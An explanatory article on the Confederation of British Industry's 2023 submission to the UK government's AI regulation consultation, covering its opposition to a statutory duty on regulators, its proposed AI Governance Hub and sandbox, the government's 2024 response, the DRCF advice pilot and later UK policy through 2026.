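# The Confederation of British Industry's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

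## The white paper, the CBI and the documents it published

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), one of the largest business lobby groups in the United Kingdom, responded in June 2023 to a government consultation on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The government had proposed that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own field, under five common principles. In its submission, *AI regulation*, the CBI backed this plan but asked for several changes. It opposed a new legal duty on regulators to take account of the principles. It wanted a coordinating body, which it called the AI Governance Hub, an extra principle about economic growth, and official guidance on who is liable when AI causes harm. It also asked for better-resourced regulators, for technical standards to stay voluntary, and for a regulatory sandbox (a supervised scheme in which firms test products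 under regulators' guidance) that would eventually cover several sectors and regulators at once.

### What the government proposed

The UK government set out its plan in a white paper, a formal statement of policy, titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Her department described the existing law on AI as a "complex patchwork". Data protection, equality and consumer law already applied to AI systems, but nothing coordinated these rules, and firms had complained of uncertainty and inconsistency.

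The government chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It argued that a chatbot sorting customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. It also declined to label whole sectors as high risk, because even in critical infrastructure some uses, such as spotting superficial scratches on machinery, carry little danger. It described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than giving it a legal definition. Adaptive systems, once trained, can draw inferences their programmers did not foresee, and autonomous systems make decisions without a person's ongoing control. Regulators could then write narrower definitions for their own fields.

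Five principles were to hold the framework together:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, with continual assessment of the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness.** AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
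- **Accountability and governance.** There should be effective oversight of the supply and use of AI, and clear lines of responsibility.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful AI decision or outcome.

The government had proposed six principles in a July 2022 policy paper and reduced them to five in the white paper, partly by merging safety with security. It drew them from the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Regulators would apply them within their existing powers, mainly by issuing guidance. Where a question such as fairness fell to more than one regulator, they would apply the principles jointly. The principles gave individuals no new rights or routes to redress.

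The government argued that a new AI regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and would probably clash with the existing expert regulators. It planned to keep those regulators consistent through a set of central functions. These would monitor and evaluate the framework, assess AI risks across the economy, scan for new developments, support sandboxes and testbeds, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those abroad. The functions would sit inside government, at least initially. In 2022 the government had planned only a small coordination layer, but many who commented on that plan argued strongly for more.

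The white paper's framework did not need an Act of Parliament at the start. The government reasoned that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to technical change. After a first period of implementation, and "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to introduce a statutory duty requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. Regulators would have to weigh the principles properly but could still use their own judgement about how they applied. If monitoring showed that the framework worked without the duty, the government would not introduce it. The duty was therefore already optional when the CBI opposed it.

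### Whom the CBI spoke for

The CBI's members are individual companies and trade associations, and its claims about its size depend on how its members are counted. *Regulating AI*, a CBI paper from early 2023, spoke "on behalf of 190,000 businesses" and put the workforce of the CBI's corporate members at nearly 7 million people, about a third of private sector employees. The June submission gave smaller numbers. It listed over 1,100 corporate members with over 2.3 million workers, and nearly 150 trade associations, through which the CBI claimed to speak for 170,000 businesses.

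Most of the businesses in either total never joined the CBI directly. The National (2023) pointed out that the great majority of the 190,000 belonged to affiliated trade bodies, and The Political Quarterly also criticised this hybrid membership for boosting the number. A small firm counts if its trade association is a member, even if nobody has asked the firm about AI. The direct membership is a better guide to whose views could have informed the submission.

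Between the two documents the CBI came close to collapse. In April 2023 the Guardian published allegations of sexual misconduct at the organisation, including a woman's claim that a senior colleague had raped her at a CBI summer party in 2019. The Treasury and ministers in the Department for Business and Trade "paused engagement" while a law firm investigated, according to the BBC's *Government shuns CBI lobby giant after rape claim*. The CBI's board dismissed the director general, Tony Danker, over separate complaints about his conduct at work, and said the newer allegations were not about him. Companies then began to leave. The factbox *What is embattled British business group the CBI* lists NatWest, John Lewis, Virgin Media O2 and the insurers Aviva, Phoenix and Zurich among those that had quit by 21 April, and Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Rolls-Royce and Santander among those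 that had paused their ties.

That same day the CBI's board suspended all policy and membership work until an extraordinary general meeting in June. Members' fees provide almost all of the group's income (Reuters, *UK businesses give vote of confidence to Confederation of British Industry reforms*). Before the meeting, the CBI announced that it needed to cut its salary costs by a third (BBC, *Scandal-hit CBI to cut jobs as it fights for survival*). On 6 June members voted on whether the group's reforms gave them the confidence to support it. The CBI announced that 93% of the 371 votes were in favour.

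The exodus of members probably explains part of the drop from 7 million employees to 2.3 million, and a change in the way the CBI counted may explain some of it too. The CBI offered no explanation in the submission. Its new director general, Rain Newton-Smith, came closest to linking the drop to departures in City A.M.'s *CBI*, a newspaper report of June 2023. She said "We've lost some members" but declined to say how many. She gave figures close to those in the submission (1,200 members with 2.5 million employees, and 120 trade associations representing 160,000 businesses) and added that the CBI was "being transparent now" about its direct membership, which it had not previously published.

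The consultation ran for twelve weeks, from 29 March to 21 June, and the CBI's suspension took up more than six of them. Ministers' reluctance to meet the group mattered less for the consultation, since anyone could respond. After the vote, a government spokesperson still promised only to deal with "business groups where appropriate", according to a second City A.M. report.

### The documents in order

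The CBI had set out most of its position before the white paper existed. On 22 February 2023 it published an article, *How AI governance can support growth*, to introduce *Regulating AI*, its response to the government's policy paper of July 2022. The CBI made three recommendations: balance decentralisation with coordination, combine principles with guidance to make an approach without legislation work, and make the UK a global leader in AI. It told members that it had developed these with businesses across the economy and would keep using its AI Working Group, a panel of members, as the white paper took shape. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons and a member of the group, was quoted in the firm's article *AI governance hub advocated by UK business group*. She called the government's direction "widely seen as the right one" but thought it would take "relentless focus on coordination".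 *Regulating AI* already included the AI Governance Hub, the growth principle and the request for liability guidance.

Five weeks later, on 29 March, the government published the white paper. Susannah Odell, the CBI's deputy director for digital, welcomed it the same day in a CBI statement, saying that businesses would value the "extra clarity" about the government's direction. She didn't mention the Hub or the possible statutory duty.

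The consultation submission is undated. In it the CBI refers to the AI summit planned for that autumn, which the government announced in early June, so the group probably finished the text in the two weeks between its members' vote and the deadline. It took the description of the Hub almost word for word from *Regulating AI*, along with the case for a growth principle and much of the passage on standards. The objection to the statutory duty was new, as were the sections on regulators' resources and sandboxes and a much longer survey of AI policy in the EU, the United States and Canada.

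The CBI said the views in its submission came from continuing work with members, through its AI Working Group, Tech Council and Innovation Council, and from conversations with individual members and experts. It also named techUK, the technology industry's trade association and a CBI affiliate. TechUK had been close to the government's plan from the outset. In *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023), it mentioned that it had supplied a quotation for the official press release on the white paper.

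In two notes in its submission, the CBI endorsed the "more detailed responses" of techUK, the technology industry's association, on three subjects: legal responsibility for AI, sandboxes, and foundation models, which are models trained on very large amounts of data that developers can adapt to many tasks. (The CBI cited questions F1 to F4 on foundation models, but the consultation had only three.) These three subjects mattered most to companies building AI models, but the CBI's own remarks on them are short. It largely deferred to techUK, so its full position on them is in techUK's submission.

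The CBI published *Why the business voice needs to be heard on AI regulation* (2023) on 18 July, nearly four weeks after the consultation closed. In it, the CBI reported that it had already responded to the white paper, though the title reads like a call to do so. It wanted members' help with what came next, including the autumn summit and a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. It also said that staff in its UK, Brussels and US offices had worked on the submission, which covered "additional CBI member priorities" as well as the government's questions.

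Benjamin Reid, the CBI's director of technology and innovation, spoke for the group from autumn 2023. In a CBI statement on 26 October 2023, he welcomed a promise by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, not to "rush to regulate" AI, and urged the government to balance its interest in the most advanced systems with help for firms adopting AI now. The government replied to the consultation on 6 February 2024, and in a CBI press statement that day Reid said ministers "should be applauded for listening to the CBI and other industry voices" in not hurrying to legislate. The CBI followed this with a longer explainer for members, which compared five of its requests with the government's decisions. The five did not include the growth principle or the liability guidance.

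### How the government counted the responses

The consultation had 33 questions, 12 closed and 21 open. Most dealt with the framework itself, and separate groups covered legal responsibility, foundation models and sandboxes. The UK government's reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), reported 409 written responses. The government removed 50 as duplicates, blanks or spam, leaving 359, of which 209 came through an online survey and 150 by email. Industry, business, trade unions and associations formed the largest group, with 132 responses, or about 37%, though the government called this "the majority". Officials also spoke to 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings.

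The CBI does not appear in the published list of respondents, but the list covers only those who used the online survey, so its absence does not show that it did not respond. The CBI twice told its members that it had responded. TechUK is also missing from the list, although its *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI* counts techUK's response among the more than 400. Both organisations probably sent their answers by email.

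Officials coded the 66 emailed responses that followed the survey's structure and added them to the statistics. They used the other 84 only for the written summaries. The CBI's submission could have been in either group, because it is continuous prose under headings that cite question numbers, with a long international section tied to no question. Nobody outside government can tell, for example, whether the published proportions for and against the statutory duty include the CBI's opposition.

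Those proportions are rough. Respondents could skip questions, and the government gave approximate shares of those who answered each one. It used "a majority" and "over half" to mean more than 50%, "many" to mean a large number short of half, "some" to mean between a tenth and a fifth, and "a small number" to mean fewer than ten. The government also warned that the sample might not represent public opinion. A number of organisations in the creative industries, for instance, sent identical or very similar answers about copyright, and officials counted each one like any other response.

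## Sector regulators without a new legal duty or a central AI regulator

The CBI agreed with the government that sector regulators should apply the five principles and that the UK did not need a separate AI regulator. But the CBI wanted the government to drop the statutory duty it expected to introduce later.

### The CBI's argument against a duty

The CBI argued that because AI has uses across the whole economy and changes quickly, "concrete regulations" would soon be out of date and would not suit a system in which each regulator looks at outcomes in its own sector. It said regulators already had strong mandates in their sectors, and a further legal duty could make them less flexible if it did not change along with the technology. The CBI accepted that regulators might act inconsistently without a shared understanding of their aims, but it thought a coordinating body, its proposed AI Governance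 Hub, would solve that problem better than a duty.

Much of this is an argument against detailed rules, whereas the duty would have obliged regulators to consider five broad principles that the CBI itself welcomed. Principles such as fairness and accountability don't go out of date when a new kind of model appears. Later in the submission, the CBI asked the government to stay ready to update regulators' mandates as AI and foreign rules developed. Those mandates come largely from Acts of Parliament, so updating them would often require legislation too.

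The CBI's own survey of other countries gives its argument mixed support. The CBI described a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as a statutory approach that still gave regulators wide flexibility, because the bill left them to define the "high impact" systems it covered. A statute can therefore leave regulators room to adapt, but according to the CBI, this flexibility also meant that Canadian businesses didn't know what the law would require of them.

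### What "due regard" would have required

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 is a well-known duty of this kind in British law. It requires public authorities to have due regard to aims such as eliminating discrimination. An authority must seriously consider those aims before it decides, but it can still give more weight to something else. If it doesn't consider them seriously, a court can set the decision aside. In 2013 the Court of Appeal quashed the government's decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people to live at home, because the minister had not properly considered the equality duty. The government then took the decision again and closed the fund in 2015.

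In *AI Whitepaper* (2023), UK Finance, the trade association for banks and other financial firms, was less hostile to such a duty than the CBI. It thought the duty might be suitable in principle and would probably strengthen the white paper's principles. Before endorsing it, however, UK Finance wanted to know how the duty would fit with regulators' existing objectives, which it presumed would prevail in a conflict. It suggested the Equality Act as one model but warned that the Act needs a whole schedule of exemptions. A data protection bill then before Parliament provided a lighter model, under which the data protection regulator would "have regard to" certain goals only when it considered them relevant. UK Finance also worried that five extra objectives might dilute or confuse regulators' mandates.

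On this reading the CBI overstated the loss of flexibility. A financial regulator could have considered the transparency principle and still let banks keep the details of their fraud detection systems secret, because disclosing them would help fraudsters. But regulators would still have needed records to show that they had considered each principle, and a company or campaign group could have gone to court claiming that they hadn't. A small regulator with few AI staff might have become slower and more defensive. The CBI didn't make this argument, though it is better than the one about outdated rules.

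### The case for a duty, or for something stronger

Over half of those who answered the consultation question on the duty agreed, somewhat or strongly, that it would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates "while retaining a flexible approach to implementation". Agreeing with that wording nominally meant rejecting the CBI's main fear, but the question combined two points, and a respondent could think that a duty would strengthen mandates without wanting Parliament to create one. Nearly a quarter of respondents said that regulators would need more resources to carry out the duty well. Others, closer to the CBI's position, warned that a rushed duty could disrupt regulation and innovation. They wanted the government to try the principles without a duty first and then reconsider whether to introduce one.

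Many respondents thought the duty was too weak. It would have required regulators to consider the principles without giving them any new power to act on them. According to the UK government, around a third of respondents wanted further statutory measures, and many of these asked for wider powers for regulators, especially to investigate AI systems. Some wanted an AI law, a new AI regulator or strict rules for certain uses. A couple of respondents thought any legal duty should fall on companies instead of regulators.

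Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation whose work on a "duty of care" had helped shape the Online Safety Bill, called the cross-sectoral "wait and see" approach "fundamentally flawed". The government expected risks to show up sector by sector and regulators to make their responses consistent afterwards. Carnegie UK thought AI was developing too fast for this, and that harms would be entrenched before separate regulators had enough evidence to act. It wanted the government to adopt a version of the precautionary principle drawn up by an official working group on risk after the food and science scares of the 1990s. Under this version, regulators act on early evidence of serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty, but usually let the activity continue while the companies responsible manage its risks.

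Carnegie UK also answered the claim that legislation dates quickly. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies equipment for use at work to test it for safety. In 2018 the government confirmed to Parliament that this covers AI and machine learning software. The Act can apply to technology that nobody had in mind in 1974 because Parliament wrote it around safe outcomes rather than particular machines. The five principles are similarly general, which weakens the CBI's case that a duty based on them would age badly.

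However, Carnegie UK did not want a central AI regulator. It agreed with the government that a new body would cause confusion, and it wanted sector regulators to keep the lead, but it complained that they lacked the money and powers for the job. It pointed out that regulators don't gain a legal right to share evidence with one another by cooperating voluntarily, as four of them do on digital issues in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

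UK Finance was much more confident in the sector model. It argued that guidance from existing regulators could fit each sector's uses and rules more easily than one AI law, and could adapt faster than an Act of Parliament. Its members had good reason to think so, because financial firms already answer to powerful regulators with detailed rules on consumer protection and the risks of using models. UK Finance accepted that other sectors might need stronger arrangements for redress. It also said the government should make it a priority to review publicly available generative AI, which it saw as a possible gap in regulation. It suggested considering a "handbrake" power that would let the government temporarily halt a use of AI that posed an extreme risk.

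Nearly all respondents agreed that regulators were best placed to apply the principles, with the government providing oversight. At the government's roundtables with industry, however, some participants said it was unclear who was responsible for regulating AI and asked for a new regulator or a clear lead among the existing ones.

### Money and expertise for regulators

The CBI supported the sector model on the condition that regulators had enough money, staff and skills. It said that limited capacity already slowed regulators' approvals and kept companies from launching products quickly. With AI, it saw "a real danger" that a poorly resourced regulator would fall behind the technology. Over a quarter of the regulators that answered a question about the support they needed asked for more technical expertise, and some said they struggled to compete with private firms for staff. Only 23 regulators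 responded to the consultation, so these responses represent a handful of organisations.

The government had asked about a pooled team of AI experts who could help several regulators. The CBI thought such a team would be valuable inside its proposed Hub, as long as it didn't weaken expertise in each sector. An expert on machine learning may know little about medical devices or aircraft, and the CBI wanted regulators to have people who understood both the technology and the industry. Over three quarters of respondents agreed that a pool would be the most effective way to fill gaps in regulators' skills. Some, like the CBI, wanted regulators to develop their own specialists and thought a pool would not be enough.

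In February 2024 the UK government announced £10 million for regulators and said it would design something more effective than the pool. Regulators had told it that they needed tools and skills for their own fields, and support that respected their independence. The government intended the money mainly to help regulators with less experience of AI pay for research and practical tools. This approach went against the majority view in the consultation, but it met the CBI's concern about sector expertise. The government did not say how it would divide the money, only that it would work with regulators to find its best uses.

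The CBI welcomed the £10 million for regulators without commenting on the amount, which was small. On the same day the government announced £80 million for AI research hubs. Carnegie UK had pointed out in 2023 that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had permission to recruit 300 people for its online safety work alone. At £50,000 each, they would cost £15 million a year, more than the whole sum for AI across all regulators. Carnegie UK had suggested a one-off increase in funding for the larger regulators, followed by charges on AI suppliers to cover the cost of assessing their products. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the £10 million clearly insufficient and called for more.

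### The government's decision in February 2024

The UK government did not introduce the duty, but said it still anticipated doing so after reviewing an initial period without one. It also promised to evaluate whether a duty was "necessary and effective", which left it free to decide against one. For the time being, it thought that working without a duty gave the framework "critical adaptability". It planned to base its decision partly on the AI strategies it had asked regulators to publish by 30 April 2024, and partly on a review of gaps in their powers.

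The CBI's position was almost the same as the white paper's, except that the CBI had asked the government to rule out a new legal duty on regulators, and the government had not done so.

The government went further on highly capable general-purpose AI, its term for the most powerful models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It acknowledged that these models didn't fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. If a hospital and a recruitment firm relied on the same biased model, for example, people could face discrimination at both. Regulators could deal with the hospital and the recruiter, but many would struggle to enforce existing rules against the model's developer. The government therefore set out a case for binding requirements on the small number of companies developing such models. These might cover transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance. It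 suggested choosing which models to include based on both the computing power used to train them and tests of what they could do.

The government would legislate only if existing safeguards were inadequate, existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and it was not confident that every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures properly. The new rules would also have to reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition. Until then, the government would rely on voluntary measures, including an agreement by leading companies to give its AI Safety Institute priority access to their models for testing. But it expected that every country would eventually need legislation.

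The CBI's praise that day for "avoiding the temptation to rush to legislate" fairly described the timing. The claim that ministers had listened to the CBI is harder to support, because their plan to wait predated its response.

The CBI's explainer for members was more misleading. In the section on its request for no statutory duty, the CBI reported that the government had confirmed there would be no "rush to regulate". The government, quoting Sunak, had used that phrase about the most powerful models. The CBI did tell members that binding measures might follow for a small number of those models, but it left out the government's statement that it still anticipated a duty on regulators. A member could easily have concluded that the government had dropped the idea.

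### UK AI legislation since 2024

The Conservatives lost the general election in July 2024 without deciding whether to give regulators a statutory duty to consider the five principles. Labour had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, much like the requirements the previous government had outlined. As of early December 2026, the UK has no such duty, general AI law or central AI regulator.

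The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, suggested that the government should consider a central body if individual regulators lacked the incentive to promote innovation, as Clifford thought they might. The body might have statutory powers to override sector rules by licensing trials of AI products. In 2023 the people asking for a central regulator had mostly wanted firmer oversight. Clifford's proposed body was meant to promote growth, as the CBI wanted, but it would have used the kind of central legal powers the CBI had opposed.

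In September 2025 the CBI (2025) said it was updating its stance on AI regulation to prepare businesses for new laws expected in 2026. The public notice did not say what would change or whether the CBI still opposed a duty on regulators.

Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, had been trying since 2023 to pass a private member's bill that would put principles for AI into law and create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and find gaps between them. In February 2026, he complained in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* that the government had still not produced a draft AI bill. He argued that regulators applied the principles unevenly because they remained voluntary, the problem the statutory duty had been meant to address. The government's legislative programme, published in May, included a Regulating for Growth Bill with powers to test AI products under relaxed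 rules. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* that the programme left the broader questions of AI regulation unresolved, and that industry groups said businesses still lacked clarity.

By the autumn the debate was mostly about the companies building the most powerful models. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson who warned against assuming that the existing framework would "always be sufficient". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told a parliamentary committee in September that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

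The government came closest to legislating through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would explore using the bill to deal with AI risks, including systems that escape human control. Within days it tabled a new clause. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), Smith says the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

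In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee pointed out that this does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. Its proposals included a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This would be far heavier than the duty the CBI opposed in 2023 and would fall directly on companies.

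The government has so far resisted a dedicated law. It wants international agreement first and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to set common standards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a BBC interview in early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. He argued that the leading developers were mostly in the United States and China, and that a British law could restrict access to their technology (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). Constantin (2026) reported the same warning in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. The CBI had argued in 2023 that rules would go out of date. Faster or more flexible legislation would not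 answer Reynolds's argument, which is about Britain's dependence on foreign companies.

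## The proposed AI Governance Hub and help for firms

The CBI wanted its AI Governance Hub not only to keep regulators consistent but also to give firms one place to ask for help.

### Overlapping rules and no first place to ask

In its early 2023 paper *Regulating AI*, the CBI warned that firms would face overlapping and fragmented rules if the government left AI entirely to sector regulators. It expected the worst problems for products with uses in several sectors and for suppliers, such as cloud computing companies, that sell to many kinds of customer. Some regulators already had well-developed work on AI, while others had barely started.

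The CBI gave the example of a financial services firm that might have to deal with three things at once. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had a framework for auditing AI. The government was planning to change the law on automated decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, was still developing its own AI guidance. The CBI complained that the firm could not tell which of these took precedence or where to go first.

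Deciding which rules take precedence is easier than the CBI suggested, because legislation overrides guidance and a firm with two regulators has to satisfy both. The firm's harder task was finding out what each regulator expected while the law and the guidance were both changing. The CBI left this example out of its June submission but kept the general complaint, which other respondents shared. Nearly half of those who answered a consultation question about applying the principles across different AI systems worried about coordination between regulators or consistency between sectors.

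### What the Hub would do

The CBI proposed that the Hub be a cross-regulatory body, a first point of contact for firms, a coordinator of skills and resources, and an adviser to central government.

The Hub would work across regulators but would not be a regulator itself. The CBI pointed to the DRCF (the forum of four digital regulators) and the Multi-Agency Advisory Service, through which health regulators coordinated their work on AI in the National Health Service. It wanted the Hub to work with both but not copy them, because their membership was limited and voluntary, which could leave gaps. The CBI did not explain how the Hub would avoid the same problem, saying only that the Hub would have to consider how to win the support of so many regulators.

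Firms would go to the Hub first when they ran into difficulty. It would offer firms and individuals guidance, examples of good practice and a roadmap of the rules. The CBI modelled this on the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises organisations on computer security.

The Hub would also work out what skills and money regulators lacked, and might support a network of "roaming" AI experts to advise them. The CBI suggested that private companies could teach regulators about new technology and business models. This would be a cheap way to spread knowledge, but regulators would be learning about products from the companies that sell them. The Hub would also advise the government on how much funding regulators needed and help departments set priorities.

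The CBI also proposed a business engagement forum where companies could raise problems that involved several regulators or that no regulator obviously covered. The CBI cited the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, as a regulator that already consulted business extensively. It mentioned civil society when arguing for more engagement, but the forum it described was for industry.

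An invented example illustrates how the Hub might have worked. A bank wants to use an AI system to decide applications for small loans. It contacts the Hub and receives a roadmap showing that data protection law covers the applicants' personal data and their rights over automated decisions, and that FCA rules cover the bank's treatment of its customers. The bank studies the Hub's examples, checks which changes to the law are coming, and takes its remaining questions to the ICO and the FCA. If either regulator lacks staff who understand the system, one of the Hub's experts can help. If other banks have the same trouble, they can raise it at the forum, and the Hub can tell ministers that the rules need attention. The bank still has to comply with each regulator's rules, because the Hub cannot approve the system.

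### Where the Hub would sit

The CBI wanted the Hub to have no enforcement powers and no statutory basis, so that regulation would stay flexible and decentralised. A body that could investigate and fine companies would have resembled the central AI regulator that the CBI and the government both opposed.

The CBI preferred to house the Hub in an Office for Future Regulation, which did not exist. It had proposed the office in 2022 as an agency within the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work. The CBI thought that an office there could look at regulation as a whole, get departments to act, and serve as a base for regulators, companies, academics and consumers.

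It considered four alternatives and found a fault in each. If an existing regulator hosted the Hub, it would become the AI regulator in practice. A voluntary agreement between regulators, like the DRCF, would not give the government enough oversight, and neither would an independent body such as the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The government's new AI Taskforce, which had £100 million of initial funding, might focus too narrowly on foundation models.

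The case for the Cabinet Office was reasonable, since a DRCF-style agreement gives nobody authority over government departments. But the ICO and the FCA are supposed to make decisions independently of ministers. A Hub at the centre of government might have put political pressure on them, particularly if it also advised on their funding. The CBI did not discuss this risk.

### Conflicts between regulators

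The Hub would have had no powers, so it probably could not have settled a real conflict between two regulators. In the bank example, suppose that the ICO wants the bank to collect as little personal data as possible, while the FCA wants evidence that the system treats different groups of customers fairly. To produce that evidence, the bank may need more data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The Hub could bring the two regulators together, and they might well find an approach that satisfied both, but if they did not, the Hub could not decide between them. Neither regulator would have to follow the Hub's guidance, and a bank that relied on it could still face enforcement action.

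The CBI said that firms would use the Hub when they began to "assess trade-offs between regulatory objectives", but it did not say who would decide if regulators disagreed. To settle a disagreement, the Hub would have needed some authority over the regulators, such as a right to demand a joint answer by a deadline. Enforcement powers over companies would not have helped. The CBI ruled out a statutory footing, the most obvious source of authority over regulators, so the Hub would have had to rely on persuasion or on ministers willing to change the law.

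### The request for a sandbox

The CBI also wanted a sandbox in which firms could try out AI products under regulators' supervision. A review by Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended that the government set up a multi-regulator AI sandbox within six months. The government had accepted this and was inclined to begin with a single sector and several regulators. The CBI thought this could be useful but warned that a single sector might be hard to isolate because AI products so often cross sectors. It asked for the sandbox to eventually cover several sectors and several regulators, with the Office for Future Regulation in charge.

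The CBI cited the success of sandboxes in financial technology and said they could help firms overcome regulatory obstacles "without reducing safety standards". It wanted the organisers to choose participants carefully, explain the relevant rules to them and share the lessons with others.

Respondents to the consultation strongly supported a sandbox. The two most popular models both involved several regulators, one in a single sector and the other across many. Respondents most often named healthcare and medical devices as the sector that would benefit most, ahead of financial services and transport, but no sector had a majority.

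### What the government set up in 2024

Nearly all respondents agreed that the central functions in the white paper would benefit the framework, and around a third thought they would be the best way to avoid overlapping or contradictory guidance. In its February 2024 response, the UK government said it had begun setting up a central function inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A new team there would monitor AI risks across the economy and prepare a risk register that regulators, departments and outside groups could use. The department would also help regulators apply the principles, and published initial guidance for them the same day.

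The government promised a steering committee of officials and key regulators by spring 2024, to share knowledge and coordinate their work. It is unclear from the public record whether the committee ever met.

These arrangements covered much of what the CBI wanted the Hub to do for regulators and ministers, but they did not give firms a place to ask questions. To provide one, the government funded a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, and chose the DRCF to run it. The CBI had criticised the limited membership of the DRCF, which is made up of the ICO, the FCA, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority.

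The pilot was not a sandbox either, because it would offer firms only help with compliance. Some respondents had suggested giving participants access to data or accreditation for their products, but the government replied that such incentives suited a supervised test environment. The CBI's explainer for members listed the pilot as the government's answer to separate requests for the Hub and the multi-sector sandbox, without mentioning that firms could not test anything in the pilot.

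### How the AI and Digital Hub pilot performed

The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and gave free, informal, non-binding advice. To qualify, a firm needed an innovative product that used AI or digital technology and offered some public benefit. Its question also had to involve at least two of the four regulators. The CBI's financial firm could have used the pilot to ask about the ICO and the FCA together. A bank would still have needed to approach the Prudential Regulation Authority separately, since that regulator, which supervises banks' financial soundness, is not a DRCF member. A medical device company with a question for the ICO and the medicines regulator would not have qualified.

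Few firms used the service. According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the service received 30 applications, gave nine firms a full response and partly helped another 11. It also published eight anonymised case studies for firms with similar problems. Most applicants were small businesses. The project cost £1.27 million, or about £63,000 for each firm it helped, although this includes setting up and advertising a new service.

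The pilot was also slow. The regulators aimed to answer within eight weeks, but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days (about 13 to 24 weeks). The DRCF nonetheless described the advice as "timely" in its conclusion. It attributed the delays to several causes, including policies regulators were still developing, vague questions that staff had to refine with applicants, and different procedures for approving advice.

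An outside consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, evaluated the pilot for the DRCF. Firms said they understood the rules better and had saved time and money, and one had made the UK a priority market after getting advice. The evaluators recommended continuing the service on a somewhat larger scale and adding other kinds of help, such as "regulatory sprints". Their evidence came from interviews, documents and feedback, which show that firms valued the advice but not how they would have managed without it.

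The pilot is also the best available test of whether regulators can reach a common position voluntarily. Every regulator involved had to approve each piece of advice, and they differed in how much risk they would accept. The DRCF said that agreeing on a text was difficult, though it became easier once staff began sharing early drafts. Every accepted applicant received an answer, but the answers covered only the issues the DRCF was "able to provide a position on". Regulators could therefore avoid a disagreement by leaving a point out. The DRCF acknowledged that its responses were not yet fully cohesive.

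This is encouraging for the CBI's idea in ordinary cases, where a firm mainly needs to know which rules apply, but less so for conflicts. The DRCF had an advantage over the CBI's proposed Hub because the regulators themselves wrote and approved the advice, yet they took months to answer a small number of questions.

After the pilot, the DRCF moved to a Thematic Innovation Hub, which focuses on one topic at a time. It began with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

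### The Regulatory Innovation Office

In October 2024, the Labour government created something closer to the CBI's Office for Future Regulation, the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO), to help new technologies get through regulation. In its first-year review, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) reported awarding £8.9 million to regulators for work that supports innovation. It had worked with more than 40 regulators, compared with the DRCF's four.

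However, RIO began with four priority sectors and was never meant to be a general adviser on AI. It was also an office within DSIT (techUK, 2026), whereas the CBI had wanted an agency in the Cabinet Office because it thought a body there would have more influence over other departments.

The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) has tested a single point of contact for firms, called the Front Door. It opened in January 2026 for robotics and defence companies. According to MLex's *UK robotics, defense companies can use Front Door to notify regulatory issues* (2026), the government said that a company needing several approvals could work on all of them directly with RIO. The second phase, from April to June, was open to every science and technology sector but offered much less. RIO's *Tell us about regulatory barriers affecting your business* (2026) describes this phase as a data-collection exercise.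 RIO would not follow up every submission, resolve firms' applications or intervene in live decisions. It planned to use the responses to design a fuller service and to publish its conclusions in autumn 2026.

### The AI Growth Lab and the Regulating for Growth Bill

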